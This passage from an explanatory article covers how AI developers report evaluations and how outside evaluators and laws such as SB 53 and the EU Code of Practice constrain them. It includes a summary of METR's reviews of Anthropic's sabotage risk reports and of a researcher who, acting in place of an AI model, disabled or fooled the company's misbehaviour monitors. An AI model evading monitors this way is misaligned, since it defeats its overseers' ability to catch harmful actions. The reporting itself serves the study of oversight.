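Developers also choose which rivals to compare against and how to run them. Suppose the shop's new version passes 87% of tasks, while one rival passes 84% and another 90%. The shop could advertise that its agent beats a leading rival by three percentage points and leave out the other. It could also spend weeks improving its own harness and run the rival's agent with default settings. Readers should check whether the comparison includes the strongest competitor and whether that competitor had the same budget and tools.

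Readers can't see any of this in the published numbers. A developer could register its tests, variants and comparisons before the first run, as medical researchers do with drug trials, to prove that it didn't select its results. Reuel and colleagues' benchmark audit has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was blank for every benchmark.

### Outside evaluators

An outsider can check for selective reporting only with enough access and time, and the freedom to publish. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Developers also use outside evaluators in several ways.

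| Arrangement | Example | What the evaluators get | What could bias or limit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | SecureBio, on the biology skills of OpenAI's Astra | Access to the model for a few days | Too little time |
| Embedded evaluators | Accenture at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products |
| Review of the developer's own risk report | METR, on Anthropic's reports | Documents that the public can't see | The developer supplies the evidence |
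| Government institute | AISI in the UK, NIST's centre in the US | Usually what the developer agrees to | Political priorities and budgets |

Outside evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra but received four, according to NPR. It had already reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

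SecureBio published the number of days, so readers can take into account how little time it had to find problems.

Payment is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence, but other business ties can threaten it too. Accenture also works with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's tools, so a harsh evaluation could hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict.

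METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their products without charging it for all the computing power. METR says this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with company employees. METR has adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where most people with the right skills have worked together.

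Government institutes don't depend on developers for income and can handle details that are too dangerous to publish. But an institute that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model still has a reason to avoid conflict with that developer.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. METR said the developer's veto changed no conclusions in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an evaluator who knows about a veto may soften a report before submitting it. A better contract would let the developer remove specific dangerous or secret details and require the evaluator to state whether the removals affect the conclusions.

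METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can add. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an early example, examined a report on sabotage (harmful actions that a model takes on its own) by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

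In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published a review of the 11 February version and another of the revised 3 March version, with an appendix on how the two versions differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but could have improved some parts with more analysis.

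METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) again published its original and updated reviews together, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

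METR's criticism does not mean that the risk was high, since a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. According to the blog thezvi, a later METR review again questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Readers would miss the weakness if they read only Anthropic's report, but a headline about METR's review might, on its own, lead them to think that METR had found a dangerous model.

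Closer access can reveal faults that no document would show. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic testing its monitors, the software that checks the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

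These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review. It had not done so when Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What the law requires

In autumn 2026, NPR reported that no law required developers to have third parties evaluate their models. Existing rules mostly require developers to assess serious risks and report what they find.

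The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a model report before it puts such a model on the market. The report has to explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe the evaluations behind that judgement. It should also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. The code also asks for independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The public may see only a summary of the report.

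California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. With each new model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

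New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days in most cases. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. NPR reports that they also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". On paper, this promise of outside review is broader than the one in California's law. However, a company that breaks the promise faces no legal penalty, while California can fine a developer up to a million dollars per violation of its law.

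| Rule | Legal force | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in the AI Act | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer discloses how far outsiders took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No compulsory evaluation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit provisions start in 2028 | Audits |
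| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies promise to work with an auditor or evaluator |

Congress could override the state duties. According to thezvi, a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in autumn 2026 would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

California's law would not cover the refund shop's test. It concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and does not address pass rates or the number of runs. A buyer who wants to see the shop's transcripts should therefore ask for access in the contract.

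### The developers' case and the critics' reply

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information and to do much of their testing themselves. A detailed account of a successful attack can help other attackers. In-house testers can find a weakness during training, when it is easier to fix, and the developer doesn't have to share an unreleased model with outsiders.

Speed also matters commercially, because a developer may be only a few months ahead of its rivals and an evaluation of 20 business days takes four weeks. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He estimates that Anthropic lost a significant part of its lead by waiting.

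Commercial secrets and legal risks also discourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that companies may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. Of the companies that declined to take part in the transparency index, one said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

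Critics reply that companies use these arguments to withhold far more than they need to. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, which shows that extensive disclosure is possible, although its model was not among the most advanced and its details would have been less useful to a rival or an attacker. A better example is that eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

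Developers have a strong case for keeping attack instructions and unpublished test questions secret, but a weak one for withholding the sampling temperature, the number of runs, the number of variants tested and how many days an outside evaluator had. Publishing these details would help readers judge a result, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use them.

The argument about speed is harder to dismiss, because a delay hurts a company more if its competitors don't wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. A common minimum would remove much of the advantage of rushing, at least among companies under the same law. Developers could also give evaluators an earlier version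 of a model for preparing tests, leaving only the final runs for the weeks before release. The evaluators would have to report which results came from which version, since late training could change the model's behaviour.
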